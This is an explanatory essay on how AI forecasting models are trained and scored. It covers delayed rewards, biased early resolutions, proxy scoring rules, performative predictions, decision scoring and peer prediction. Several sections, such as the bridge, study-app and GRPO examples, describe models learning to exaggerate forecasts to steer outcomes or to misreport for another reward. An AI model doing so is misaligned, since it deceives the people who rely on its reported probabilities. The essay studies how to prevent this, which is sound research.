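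Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in base models, but finds that it can't make a weak model as good as the best ones. Prize-winning bots used an average of about 1.7 research sources, while the others used 1.0. Most winners also combined several forecasts, adjusted the result for calibration and kept it within fixed limits. A developer can therefore get some of the benefits of calibration training without changing the model's weights. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* adds that the nine-month estimate was about nine months old by July 2026, and that several people in the field thought it was too low.

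Some leading systems include specially trained models. Torchcast, which held the top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July, combines commercial models with ones it has trained itself. But its method is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell how much the training contributes or whether it used a proper scoring rule.

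## Waiting for the answer: delayed rewards

Developers can also prevent leakage by having the model forecast events that haven't happened yet and rewarding it once they know the outcomes. But the reward comes late, and the questions that resolve first can be a badly biased sample of the questions asked.

### A daily training cycle

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a model on new questions every day. The system collects upcoming events from 72 websites and uses templates to turn them into yes/no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. A language model then removes questions that are unimportant, unsafe to publish or impossible to settle with public evidence. About 2,000 questions a day remain, many of them nearly identical. The system balances the subject areas, groups similar questions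 within each area and keeps one from each group, which leaves 500.

At 20:00 the model receives the questions, which should all have answers the next day. It makes four separate attempts at each question, searching the web at least once per attempt and ending with a probability. The system stores each rollout, including the search results. At 20:30 the following evening, the system looks up the outcomes on the original websites and gives each stored rollout a reward equal to the negative Brier score, or −1 if the model's answer was unreadable. GRPO then updates the model's weights. The update affects how the model searches, reasons and forecasts, but doesn't train it to reproduce the search results.

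Han and colleagues ran this cycle for eight days on three small open models with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They saved a copy of each model after every day of training and tested all the copies on the same day's questions. With more training, accuracy generally rose, while the Brier loss and calibration error (ECE) fell. They plot these gains but don't state their size. In a separate four-day run with the smallest model, training on more questions per day generally gave better forecasts.

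Some of the gains may have been easy to get. The accuracy measure counts a forecast of exactly 50% as a Yes, and a question about a two-degree temperature range will usually resolve No. A model that learned to forecast 45% instead of 50% on such questions would improve its accuracy and its Brier loss without learning anything about the weather in Dallas.

A single day's questions also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because one fall in the stock market can settle many of them. When Han and colleagues tested six leading AI agents on a harder set of daily questions, all six did much worse on the third day than on the other three. The copies of the trained models at least faced identical questions, so a hard day alone would not favour the later copies.

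The fall in calibration error is a little surprising, because the system normalises rewards within each group of four rollouts. In standard GRPO, this includes dividing by the group's standard deviation, which made other forecasting models overconfident. Eight days of training may have been too short for overconfidence to appear, or the models may have been so badly calibrated at the start that they improved anyway.

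### What the delay costs

In five days of observation, an average of 36% of the questions had no answer when the system checked. Some websites published late, and some events were postponed or cancelled. Waiting one more evening reduced the share to 20%. The system discarded unanswered questions, so eight days of training would have produced only about 2,600 scored questions per model. A developer using past events could have the same number on the first day.

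Another problem with longer delays is that the model changes between making a forecast and receiving its reward. Suppose it forecasts on 1 January whether the bridge will open by 1 June, while also training every day on next-day questions. By June it has been through about 150 rounds of updates, and the stored January rollout is *stale*, meaning it contains reasoning that the current model might never produce. Feedback on that rollout is therefore less useful for adjusting the current model.

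Many algorithms partly correct for this. The version of GRPO that Turtel and colleagues used on Polymarket questions compares each word's probability under the current model with its probability when the model wrote it. If the probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio is 1.5, and the word counts one and a half times as much in the update. But the update stops making a word more likely once the ratio is above 1.2 if the rollout earned an above-average reward, and stops making it less likely once the ratio is below 0.8 if the reward was below average.

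These limits keep training stable when the rollouts are slightly old. After 150 rounds, many ratios could be outside the limits, and much of the delayed feedback would go unused. The correction also works one word at a time, so it doesn't account for whether the current model would have written the preceding words.

The developer could instead keep the January evidence and have the June model make a new forecast from it. That forecast wouldn't be stale, but the model has trained on events from January to May, and some of them may reveal the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a model that trains on who won an election and then has to forecast who will win the primaries. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but the model then only practises short-range forecasts, because it always knows about events up to shortly before the one it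 is forecasting. The developer has to choose between a genuine long-range forecast by an outdated model and a current model's forecast that may benefit from hindsight.

Slow feedback also affects which questions developers ask. Next-day questions can provide 150 rewards in the time the bridge question takes to provide one. FutureWorld uses only next-day questions, so its models may learn a lot about reading the latest weather report and little about how often construction projects finish on time. Good calibration one day ahead doesn't show that a model is well calibrated six months ahead. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues could mix different horizons in each training batch because all the events were already over.

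### Why early answers are a biased sample

Mixing horizons in live training creates a subtler problem. Suppose a developer asks 100 questions in January about whether something will happen by June. Thirty will resolve Yes, 15 of them by March. A question can resolve Yes as soon as the event happens, but it can resolve No only after the deadline passes. If the developer trains in March on every question that has resolved, all 15 of her examples will be Yeses.

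A proper scoring rule gives the model the highest reward for answering 100% on those 15 questions. The rule makes honesty the best strategy only for the mix of questions that get scored. If the model then answers 100% to all 100 questions, its average Brier loss in June is 0.70, while always answering 30% would give 0.21.

In practice, a few questions may resolve No early, for example because a candidate withdraws from a race. This makes the bias smaller but doesn't remove it:

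| Questions | Yes | No | Share Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, in June | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Resolved by March, if no No comes early | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| Resolved by March, if a tenth of the Noes come early | 15 | 7 | 68% |

In general, let p be the true chance of a Yes. Let a be the chance that a question which will end in Yes has resolved by now, and b the same chance for a question which will end in No. Among the resolved questions, the odds of a Yes are

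p/(1 − p) × a/b.

There is no bias if a and b are equal. They are roughly equal for the Dallas question, because one temperature reading settles it either way. For a catastrophe that leaves nobody to record it, a is zero no matter how long the developer waits.

The bias can also favour No. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. The question could resolve to No at any time, but it couldn't resolve to Yes before 2026. A forecaster who knew that it had resolved by 2025 could therefore infer that the answer was No without knowing anything about her health. A model in training can learn which kinds of question go with which answer from the rewards alone, without reasoning this out.

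Published datasets contain such questions. One dataset, limited to questions that had resolved by January 2024, included a question on whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of that dataset had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, the resolution date made at least 10% of the questions trivial.

FutureWorld may have a mild form of the same bias. Han and colleagues describe the discarded questions as wasted computing and lost training signal, but discarding them could also mislead the model. For example, a question might ask whether a scheduled event will take place tomorrow. If the system drops such questions when the event is postponed, the model sees too few cases of events failing to happen on time.

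### Correcting the sample

The safest remedy is to hold every reward, including those for the 15 early Yeses, until the question's scheduled close. In the Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues applied the same principle to their test set by using only questions originally scheduled to close before they built the set.

This leaves the developer with nothing from the January batch to train on in March. She can still use older batches if she takes every question that was scheduled to close between January and March, regardless of when she asked it or how it resolved. Some of these will be long-range questions from the previous year, although their stored rollouts will be the most stale. She must select by the scheduled closing date because selecting by the actual resolution date would bring back the bias.

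She can also ask about nearer deadlines. If she asks whether each of the 100 events will happen by March, she will have all the answers in March, 15 Yes and 85 No. The model learns something about the same events from these answers, but not how likely they are to happen between March and June.

The developer can use the early answers by correcting for the missing ones, dividing each reward by the chance that a question with that outcome would have resolved by now. In the last row of the table, each Yes then counts twice and each No ten times, which restores the 30 to 70 ratio. The factors a and b cancel out, so the expected score is proportional to the ordinary one and an honest report again scores best in expectation.

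The weights have to be estimated from older questions, and large weights make training noisy, since 7 questions now represent 70. Standard GRPO would also cancel the weights, because it divides by the standard deviation of a question's rewards, which removes any factor that multiplies all of them. And if no question can resolve No early, there are no Noes to give extra weight to.

### Scoring against an estimate

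Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, propose a way to score forecasts immediately. One of their examples is whether humans will have travelled to Mars by 2030. Few forecasters would wait that long for payment, or trust that the organisation running the forecasts would still exist. The proposal is to score the report r against an estimate of the event's probability that is already available, called a proxy. Writing e for the proxy, the score is

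1 − (r − e)².

This is the Brier score with its sign reversed and 1 added, except that e replaces the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if and only if the proxy is *unbiased*, meaning that its average value equals the event's true probability, whatever that probability is. The reason is that the expected squared distance between r and e is

(r − average of e)² + variance of e.

The forecaster can't affect the variance, so she does best by reporting the average of e. The proxy can be wrong every time and still reward honesty, as long as its errors average zero. The actual outcome is an unbiased proxy too. If an event has a 30% chance, the outcome is always 0 or 1, but it averages 0.3.

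Other scoring rules can work with other proxies. Scoring a report by its plain distance from the outcome encourages exaggeration, but the same rule rewards honesty if the outcome is replaced by a proxy whose median equals the true probability.

An unbiased proxy can solve the problem of the missing Noes. Suppose the developer knows from experience that half of the events that happen by June have already happened by March. In March, she sets the proxy to 2 for each event that has happened and to 0 for every other event. Its average over the 100 questions is 15 × 2/100 = 0.30, so the best report is 30%, even though no question has resolved No. (Witkowski and colleagues keep the proxy between 0 and 1, but the algebra doesn't require it.) This works only if her estimate of the timing is accurate. If 60% of the eventual Yeses arrive by March, the proxy averages 0.36, and the model learns to report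 36%.

For questions where nothing has happened yet, the proxy usually has to come from somebody's judgement. This makes it harder to meet the condition that the forecaster expects the proxy to equal her own credence on average. Suppose a model thinks the bridge has a 10% chance of opening by June but expects the average estimate of a group of forecasters to be 60%. Under the proxy rule, the model maximizes its expected score by reporting 60%, and honestly reporting 10% would lower that score by 0.25. The mistaken grader created the same problem.

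A later estimate can meet the condition more easily than a simultaneous one. Suppose the proxy is next month's market price. If the model expects traders to know by then everything it knows now, and to price the bet accurately, its best prediction of that price is its own credence. But if it has information that the traders won't get, it scores better by predicting their mistaken price than by reporting its credence. Later verdicts by experts or stronger models carry the same risk.

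Witkowski and colleagues tested a simultaneous proxy on data from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They had 5,728 forecasts by 426 people on 98 questions. For each question, they took the average forecast m and moved it away from 50% with the formula

m²/(m² + (1 − m)²),

which turns 0.70 into 0.84. They did this because an average can be too cautious when people have different evidence. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80% of the time or one that does so 20% of the time, and two people each see one flip of it. Each person who sees heads should put the chance of heads on the next flip at 68%, but if both saw heads, the right answer given all the evidence is about 76%.

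They then compared pairs of forecasters who had answered many of the same questions. With 30 questions, the proxy scores identified the better forecaster an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on actual outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better, probably because a single outcome is very noisy. Scoring on one outcome gives the higher score to whoever made the more extreme forecast in the direction that turned out to be right, while the proxy gives it to whoever was closer to a sensible estimate.

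The proxy's lower ceiling suggests that it was somewhat biased. The test also used existing forecasts, so it couldn't show how people would behave if their pay depended on the proxy. Witkowski and colleagues note that forecasters would have to know what the bias was to exploit it, and consider such knowledge unlikely. But a language model could learn the bias in training, just as it could learn a resolver's regular mistakes.

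## When a report changes the outcome or the reporter has other stakes

Even under a proper scoring rule, forecasters may have a reason to misreport if their reports affect the event or if they have something else at stake.

A *performative prediction* is one that affects whether the predicted event happens. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips, but the industry adopted it as a shared roadmap, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts. A prediction can also make the predicted event less likely. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a candidate's supporters may stay at home if a prediction market makes victory look inevitable.

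People may even respond to an AI prediction they haven't seen. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered participants a box containing $1 and a second box containing either $3 or nothing. An AI had supposedly put $3 in the second box only if it predicted that the participant would leave the first one. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Yet 41% of participants left the guaranteed dollar, compared with 26% when a random wheel had set the contents.

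In a later version with five rounds, the supposed AI repeated one prediction for each person, and its accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Part of the rise came from people whom the AI always predicted would take both boxes. That prediction left the second box empty, so they learned to take both.

### How exaggeration can beat accuracy

Suppose a published forecast that the bridge will open by 1 June encourages the contractor to hire more workers, so that a forecast of r makes the chance of opening on time 0.3 + 0.5r. The only accurate report is 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Researchers call such a report a *fixed point*, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes once she has made it.

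The Brier loss has one part for misreporting and one for uncertainty about the event, as shown earlier. In this example, the forecaster can influence both:

| Report | Actual chance | Loss from misreporting | Loss from uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Claiming certainty adds 0.04 to her expected loss through inaccuracy, but it also makes the event easier to predict, which reduces the loss by 0.08. If she reports r, her total expected loss is 0.3 − 0.1r, so she does best by reporting 1, even though the event then has only a 0.8 chance of happening.

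Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that switching to a different strictly proper rule can't prevent this in general. Suppose the forecaster starts from the accurate report and changes it very slightly. If the event's probability stayed fixed, this would barely lower her expected score, which is flat at its peak. But the change also shifts that probability, and she gains if the outcome that gives her the higher score becomes more likely. The incentive disappears only if her score would be the same whether or not the event happens. Under a strictly proper rule, that can be true of at most one report, which is 0.5 for the Brier, log and spherical scores.

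A forecaster can sometimes score higher by steering the outcome than by reporting accurately, even when the forecast's influence is dampened and only one accurate report exists. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that if the function linking the forecast to the outcome's probability is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a score-maximizing report between 0 and 1 is almost never exactly accurate.

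### How inaccurate the best report can be

Let s be the amount by which the event's probability rises per unit of the report, which is 0.5 for the bridge. For a yes/no event, the gap between the best report r and the actual probability is

s × G′(r)/G″(r),

where G′ and G″ are the slope and curvature of the scoring rule's curve at r. (If the best report is 0 or 1, the gap can be smaller.) The slope measures how much more the forecaster earns if the event happens, and so how much she wants to steer. The curvature measures how much she pays for misreporting.

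The gap is at most s/2 under the Brier score, or 0.25 for the bridge, and at most about 0.22s under the log score, or 0.11. The best report for the bridge under the log score is about 0.82, which makes the actual chance 0.71. The log score therefore roughly halves the error in this case, from 0.20 to 0.11, and stops the forecaster from claiming certainty.

For yes/no events, designers can make the gap between the best report and the actual chance as small as they like if they know a limit on the forecaster's influence. Oesterheld and colleagues use a curve whose slope grows exponentially, which makes G′/G″ the same small number everywhere. With a slope proportional to e^(50r), the best report for the bridge is 0.62 and the actual chance is 0.61.

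The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. This curve penalizes a small error near two-thirds about 4,000 times as much as the same error near one-half. A model trained on such a score might learn very little about events with an even chance. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with a similar guarantee has this drawback.

The method also requires that the forecaster can misreport in only two directions, up and down. With three or more outcomes, there are many directions, and no proper rule can remove the incentive to misreport in all of them. When the forecaster's influence is small, the remaining error is at least proportional to that influence. In 948 simulated worlds with five outcomes each, the best report under the Brier score was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the actual probabilities. The simulated worlds respond to forecasts in a simple way and often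 strongly, so these results are weak evidence of how large the errors would be in practice.

Accuracy alone may not be enough either. In another of their examples, a newspaper's forecast affects whether depositors run on a bank, and reports of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 for a report of 10% or 90% and 0.24 for 60%. The best score is therefore the same whether the bank is probably safe or probably doomed, although the difference matters to depositors.

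### Scoring only the error

Training with some objectives does converge to accurate reports. These objectives compare possible reports as if the outcomes would be the same whichever report was made.

Suppose a developer publishes a forecast of 0.9 for each of many similar bridges, and 75% open on time. She retrains the model on those results, so it reports 0.75 for the next ones, and 67.5% of those open on time. Repeating this brings the reports ever closer to 0.6. In the bank example, the same procedure would settle at 10% if the first forecast was below 60% and at 90% if it was above, but at least the model wouldn't be choosing between a safe bank and a run.

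*Regret* leads to the same answer. It compares the forecaster's score with what a better report would have earned on the outcomes her own report produced. If she reports 1 for the bridge, her expected loss is 0.20, but a report of 0.8 would have lost only 0.16 on the same outcomes, so her regret is 0.04. If she reports 0.6, her expected loss is higher, at 0.24, but her regret is zero. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, over many rounds, average regret approaches zero if and only if average prediction error does.

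In both cases, the regret equals the misreporting column of the table. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose scoring that part alone. If the same forecast r produces n independent outcomes and a share f of them are Yes, the estimated loss is

(r − f)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1).

The second term removes the part of the gap that chance alone would produce, so the estimate is right on average and accurate reports have the lowest expected loss. Computing it requires at least two outcomes for the same forecast, so it can't be used for a single bridge or bank run.

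In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) instead keeps the ordinary score and adds audits. The bridge example is one case of Chan's "drift" model, in which an event's chance moves part of the way toward the forecast. Suppose the forecaster also expects an audit penalty of (k/2)(r − 0.6)². Her best report is then 0.6 + 0.1/k, which is 0.7 when k is 1 and 0.61 when k is 10. Higher penalties move her report closer to the truth but never all the way, because the penalty for a tiny lie is negligible.

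Chan proposes paying a constant amount and relying on audits for the whole incentive. But the auditor then has to know what an honest report would have been, and Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look just as plausible as an honest one. It is also unclear how to penalize an algorithm for failing an audit, and in training the auditor would in effect be another grader.

In another of Chan's models, a confident forecast pulls the event's chance back toward 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. The best report is then too cautious instead of too confident. Readers who don't know which kind of influence a forecast has can't correct for it.

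### Forecasts that decide what people do

Sometimes no report can be accurate because the report changes the outcome. In a simplified example from Boeken and colleagues, a government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak is above 50%, and the distancing prevents the outbreak. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the government does nothing and the outbreak happens.

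The forecaster can avoid this by giving two conditional forecasts, one for what happens with distancing and one for what happens without it. Her report then no longer affects the right answer to either question. But she has a new way to cheat, because her report still affects whether distancing happens and therefore which forecast can be scored.

Suppose a company is choosing between project A, which has a 50% chance of success, and project B, which has a 25% chance. An adviser reports a chance for each, and the company picks the project with the higher reported chance and applies the Brier score only to that forecast. If the adviser is honest, the company picks A and she expects to lose 0.25. If she reports 20% for A and 25% for B, it picks B and she expects to lose only 0.19. Her report on B is accurate, and nobody discovers the lie about A because the company never tries A.

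This example comes from Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve the problem if the company always takes the best-looking option. Later work avoids this result by dropping one or another of its assumptions.

One way to remove the incentive to lie is to choose partly at random. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) give every option some chance of being chosen and divide the score by that chance, the same weighting that corrected for questions that resolve early. If the company picks the worse-looking project 1% of the time, it multiplies the score by 100 when it does. An honest adviser then has an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44, whichever project looks better. Reporting 20% for A adds 0.09 to that loss, so the adviser no longer gains by lying.

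However, the company must occasionally choose a project it believes to be worse. That may be tolerable for an investment but not for a dangerous operation. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that very small chances of such a choice would require very large amounts of training data.

The company could instead pay the adviser in shares, which gives her a reason to recommend the best project because she profits when the company does. Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that offering shares at a range of prices also reveals how valuable she expects the project to be. But they prove that, in general, no payment can strictly reward her for honestly reporting anything more, such as the probability of a particular outcome, without distorting her recommendation. Boeken and colleagues find an exception. If the company knows that the best option beats every other by at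 least some margin, it can add an accuracy bonus too small to outweigh that margin. Both schemes need a way to measure how good the result was, which may be the hardest part when the decision isn't about profit.

### Making predictors compete

Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors. Each predictor's reward is its own accuracy score minus the average of the others' accuracy scores. Steering the company to an easier question raises everyone's accuracy score equally, so no predictor gains from it.

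Suppose two predictors both know the true chances for projects A and B, and the company uses the more favourable of their two forecasts for each project. If one predictor reports 20% for A and the other honestly reports 50%, the company still picks A, and the liar scores 0.09 less than the honest predictor. If both report 20%, the company picks B and they tie. Either could then gain 0.09 by reporting 50% instead, so the joint lie isn't stable. Hudson proves that honesty about the best option is stable, and that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores of this kind can make it stable.

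The proof assumes that all the predictors know the same true probabilities. If one of them knew more than its rival about project B, it could expect to win whenever the company chose B, which would give it a reason to exaggerate B's prospects. Hudson leaves this case to future work. The predictors also have only a weak reason to be honest about options that the company doesn't choose, although a rival could exploit a drastic lie about one.

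Hudson tested the method in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated user chose actions based on a model's forecasts, and the training algorithm could track each forecast's effect on that choice. With ordinary training, the model became more accurate about the actions the user took but less accurate about actions overall, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy and the user's results kept improving.

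The experiment also started from a model that had already learned to steer. Zero-sum training between two differing forecasts from the same model reduced steering faster and further than removing the reward for it. These results show that competition can counter steering. But because Hudson had deliberately rewarded steering, they don't show how often ordinary training produces it.

### Prizes and other stakes

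Competition has the opposite effect when only the winner gets a prize. Suppose one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and another thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes how Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of winning a prize.

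A contest that picks its winner without randomness can't always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest. There are infinitely many possible reports but only a limited number of possible winners, so some different reports must produce the same result. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues therefore use a lottery in which a better score brings a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each can start with a 50% chance, which then rises or falls by half the difference between their Brier scores. If they report 80% and 90% and the event happens, their chances become 48.5% and 51.5%. If it doesn't, they become 58.5% and 41.5%. Under this lottery, a forecaster maximizes her expected chance of winning by reporting her credence.

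A single lottery gives the better forecaster only a slightly higher chance of winning. One proposal for contests with many events is to run a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. This version rewards honesty only if learning the result of one event would not change forecasters' beliefs about the others.

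A developer who tests many models on a small set of questions and keeps only the top scorer is also running a winner-take-all contest. This could favour exaggeration, as standard GRPO does within each group of rollouts.

A reporter's other stakes don't give her a reason to misreport if her report can't affect them. A forecaster who has bet on the bridge opening still does best by reporting her credence, as long as her report doesn't influence the contractor, because the bet pays the same whatever she reports. If the report does affect the stake, she may gain by misreporting. When an adviser prefers one project for personal reasons, for example, the company could in principle compensate her for losing it, but it would need to know how much she cares. Chen and colleagues mention this approach from earlier work.

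A language model's most obvious outside stake is another reward. Suppose a developer combines the Brier score with a user-satisfaction reward that rises linearly by 0.1 as the report goes from 0 to 1, because users like good news. The best report is then the model's credence plus 0.05, up to a maximum of 1. Outsiders can have stakes too. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that adversaries could create or manipulate prediction markets because they expect developers to train on them.

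### Does training teach a model to steer?

When a model trains on past questions, its report can't change the recorded outcome, so the reward doesn't favour influencing the world. If 60% of comparable bridges opened on time, reporting 0.6 earns a higher average reward than reporting 1 or any other number. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on historical data may never learn to consider the effects of its forecasts. It might then try to match its forecast to what it expects to happen, and the only stable result of that process is an accurate report.

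But a model's answers to past questions can't show whether it has learned to report what it believes or to choose whichever report it expects to score best, because both approaches give the same answers on those questions. Once people act on the forecasts, a model using the first approach would report 0.6 for the bridge, and one using the second would report 1. Hudson lists this kind of generalisation as one way steering could arise without any direct reward for it. Steering could also arise if a model searches over possible reports for the one with the highest expected score, or if developers or customers keep choosing whichever models score best in real use.

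Training on past questions gives a model no reason to learn to steer outcomes through its forecasts, but it doesn't penalise a model that would do so if it could. Steering may still not arise, because considering a forecast's effects takes extra reasoning that this training never rewards. However, a capable model may do this reasoning anyway, having learned about influence from its other training.

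Depending on the algorithm, live training can directly reward steering the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that training tends toward accurate reports if the developer can calculate how the score changes with the report while holding the observed outcome fixed. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO instead reinforce any highly rewarded report, even if it scored higher because it changed the outcome.

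Suppose a study app tells each student their chance of finishing a course, and encouragement works as it did for the bridge, so that a forecast of r makes the chance 0.3 + 0.5r. Forecasts of 100% would have an average reward of −0.20, compared with −0.24 for accurate forecasts of 60%. A policy-gradient method that compared rewards across students would teach the model to forecast 100% for every student, even though a fifth of them would not finish.

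The incentive is weaker when several rollouts share one outcome. Suppose three rollouts report 0.6 for the bridge, and the developer publishes a fourth that reports 1. The bridge's chance of opening becomes 0.8, and all four rollouts have an expected loss of 0.20. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the published rollout gains no advantage from moving the outcome. This resembles Hudson's zero-sum scoring, but it is only a partial defence. If the forecast had a stronger influence, the bridge's chance of opening would be closer to 1 than to 0.6, and the exaggerated report would score better than the others.

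For many live questions, such as tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, there is little risk that a forecast will change the outcome. Where a forecast could influence the outcome, a developer can keep it private until the outcome is known, so that training doesn't reward the model for steering the outcome. But the model may still behave differently when people read its forecasts, so some researchers try to design predictors that are indifferent to their own effects.

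## Questions that never resolve: scoring reports against other reports

A developer can keep a forecast private until she knows the outcome only if there will be an outcome. Many questions never get one, for different reasons:

- Counterfactuals concern things that didn't happen, such as whether the bridge would have opened on time if the contractor had hired more workers.
- Causal claims compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If traffic falls after the city introduces a toll, nobody can observe the same weeks without the toll.
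- Hidden facts have a definite answer that nobody will find out, such as whether a weld buried in the bridge's concrete has a crack.
- Value judgements, such as whether the bridge was worth cutting down a wood for, may not depend on any fact that an observer could record.
- Vague claims, such as that the bridge will "transform" the town, have no agreed test.

Question writers can make some vague claims checkable by choosing a measure, such as house prices in five years, although the measure may miss what people cared about. Randomised trials can settle some causal claims about large numbers of similar cases. For other claims, researchers either ask a related question that will have an outcome or score each report against other reports.

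### Conditional questions

People usually replace a causal question with two conditional ones. To find out whether a mask mandate saves lives, someone can ask how many people will die this year if there is a mandate and how many if there isn't. At the end of the year, she scores the forecast whose condition came true and discards the other.

If a conditional forecast is scored only when its condition occurs, a proper scoring rule rewards honesty as long as the forecast doesn't influence whether that happens. The adviser who talked down project A did have that influence. But the incentive is weak for unlikely conditions. If the condition has a 1% chance of occurring, a misreport lowers the expected score by a hundredth as much as it would on an ordinary question.

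Even honest answers can mislead about causes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) points out that governments are more likely to impose mask mandates when a pandemic is bad. Suppose severe and mild waves are equally likely, the government imposes a mandate in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones, and a mandate cuts deaths by a fifth.

| | Deaths in a severe wave | Deaths in a mild wave | Honest conditional forecast |
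|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 80,000 | 16,000 | 67,200 |
| No mandate | 100,000 | 20,000 | 36,000 |

The mandate saves lives in both kinds of wave, but comparing the two forecasts suggests that it nearly doubles deaths. Karger and colleagues therefore prefer to ask what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. That is the right question, but we can score the answer against events only if the government acts at once, and even then we can't see what would have happened without the policy.

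AI systems that match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions may not do so on conditional ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found in a test about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. Those systems are now out of date, and several forecasting companies offer conditional forecasts as a feature. The experts Alexander interviewed thought current systems were still worse than top superforecasters and would improve gradually. The institute is working on a new benchmark.

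For causal questions, they suggested combining many conditional forecasts. In the mask example, a forecaster who considered severe and mild waves separately would find the one-fifth saving in each. Ten yes/no background factors would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but not for an AI. At least one company already does something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works. The method can correct only for factors that somebody thought to include.

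The institute is measuring skill at causal forecasting with *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can replay a saved game many times to see the full range of outcomes, then change one thing and measure its effect. Causal questions about the game therefore have correct answers. The real world is harder to predict, but Alexander hopes that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting will be similar in both.

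### Peer prediction

Scoring reports against other reports is hard because simply paying people to agree can punish honesty. Suppose two inspectors separately scan the buried weld. One in ten such welds has a crack. The scan shows a crack in 80% of cracked welds and, by mistake, in 10% of sound ones. If one inspector's scan shows a crack, there is only a 43% chance that her colleague's scan shows one too. If she is paid for agreeing with him, she can expect to earn more by reporting "no crack".

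In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser solved this problem with a proper scoring rule. The organiser converts the inspector's report into a forecast of her colleague's report. If she reports a crack, he enters a 43% chance that her colleague will report one. If she doesn't, he enters 12%. He then scores this forecast against the colleague's actual report. If the colleague is honest, her expected Brier losses are as follows:

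| Her scan shows | She reports "crack" | She reports "no crack" |
|---|---|---|
| A crack | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| No crack | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Honesty has the lower loss in both rows. If each inspector expects the other to be honest, neither can gain by lying, which makes honesty an *equilibrium*. This works because an inspector expects a different report from her colleague depending on her own scan result. The inspectors also have to agree on how common cracks are and how often the scan is wrong. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) note in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that the organiser has to know these shared beliefs too.

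There are other equilibria. If the colleague always reports "no crack" without looking at his scan, she does best to do the same. Each then loses only 0.014, less than the average of 0.127 when both are honest. Always reporting "crack" is also an equilibrium, with a loss of 0.33.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, works without the organiser knowing what the respondents believe beforehand. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Let x_k be the share who give answer k, and y_k the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. A respondent who answers k and predicts a share of p_j for each answer j receives

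ln(x_k / y_k) + α × Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j),

where α is a positive weight. The first part, the information score, is high for answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part is a log score for the respondent's prediction, shifted so that a perfect prediction earns zero.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Eighty percent wrongly say yes and predict that 95% of people will say yes. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg and that most people will get it wrong, so they predict that 80% will say yes. With α = 1, each person who says no scores 1.11 and each person who says yes scores −0.28. The minority does well because 20% of people said no, while the typical prediction was about 7%.

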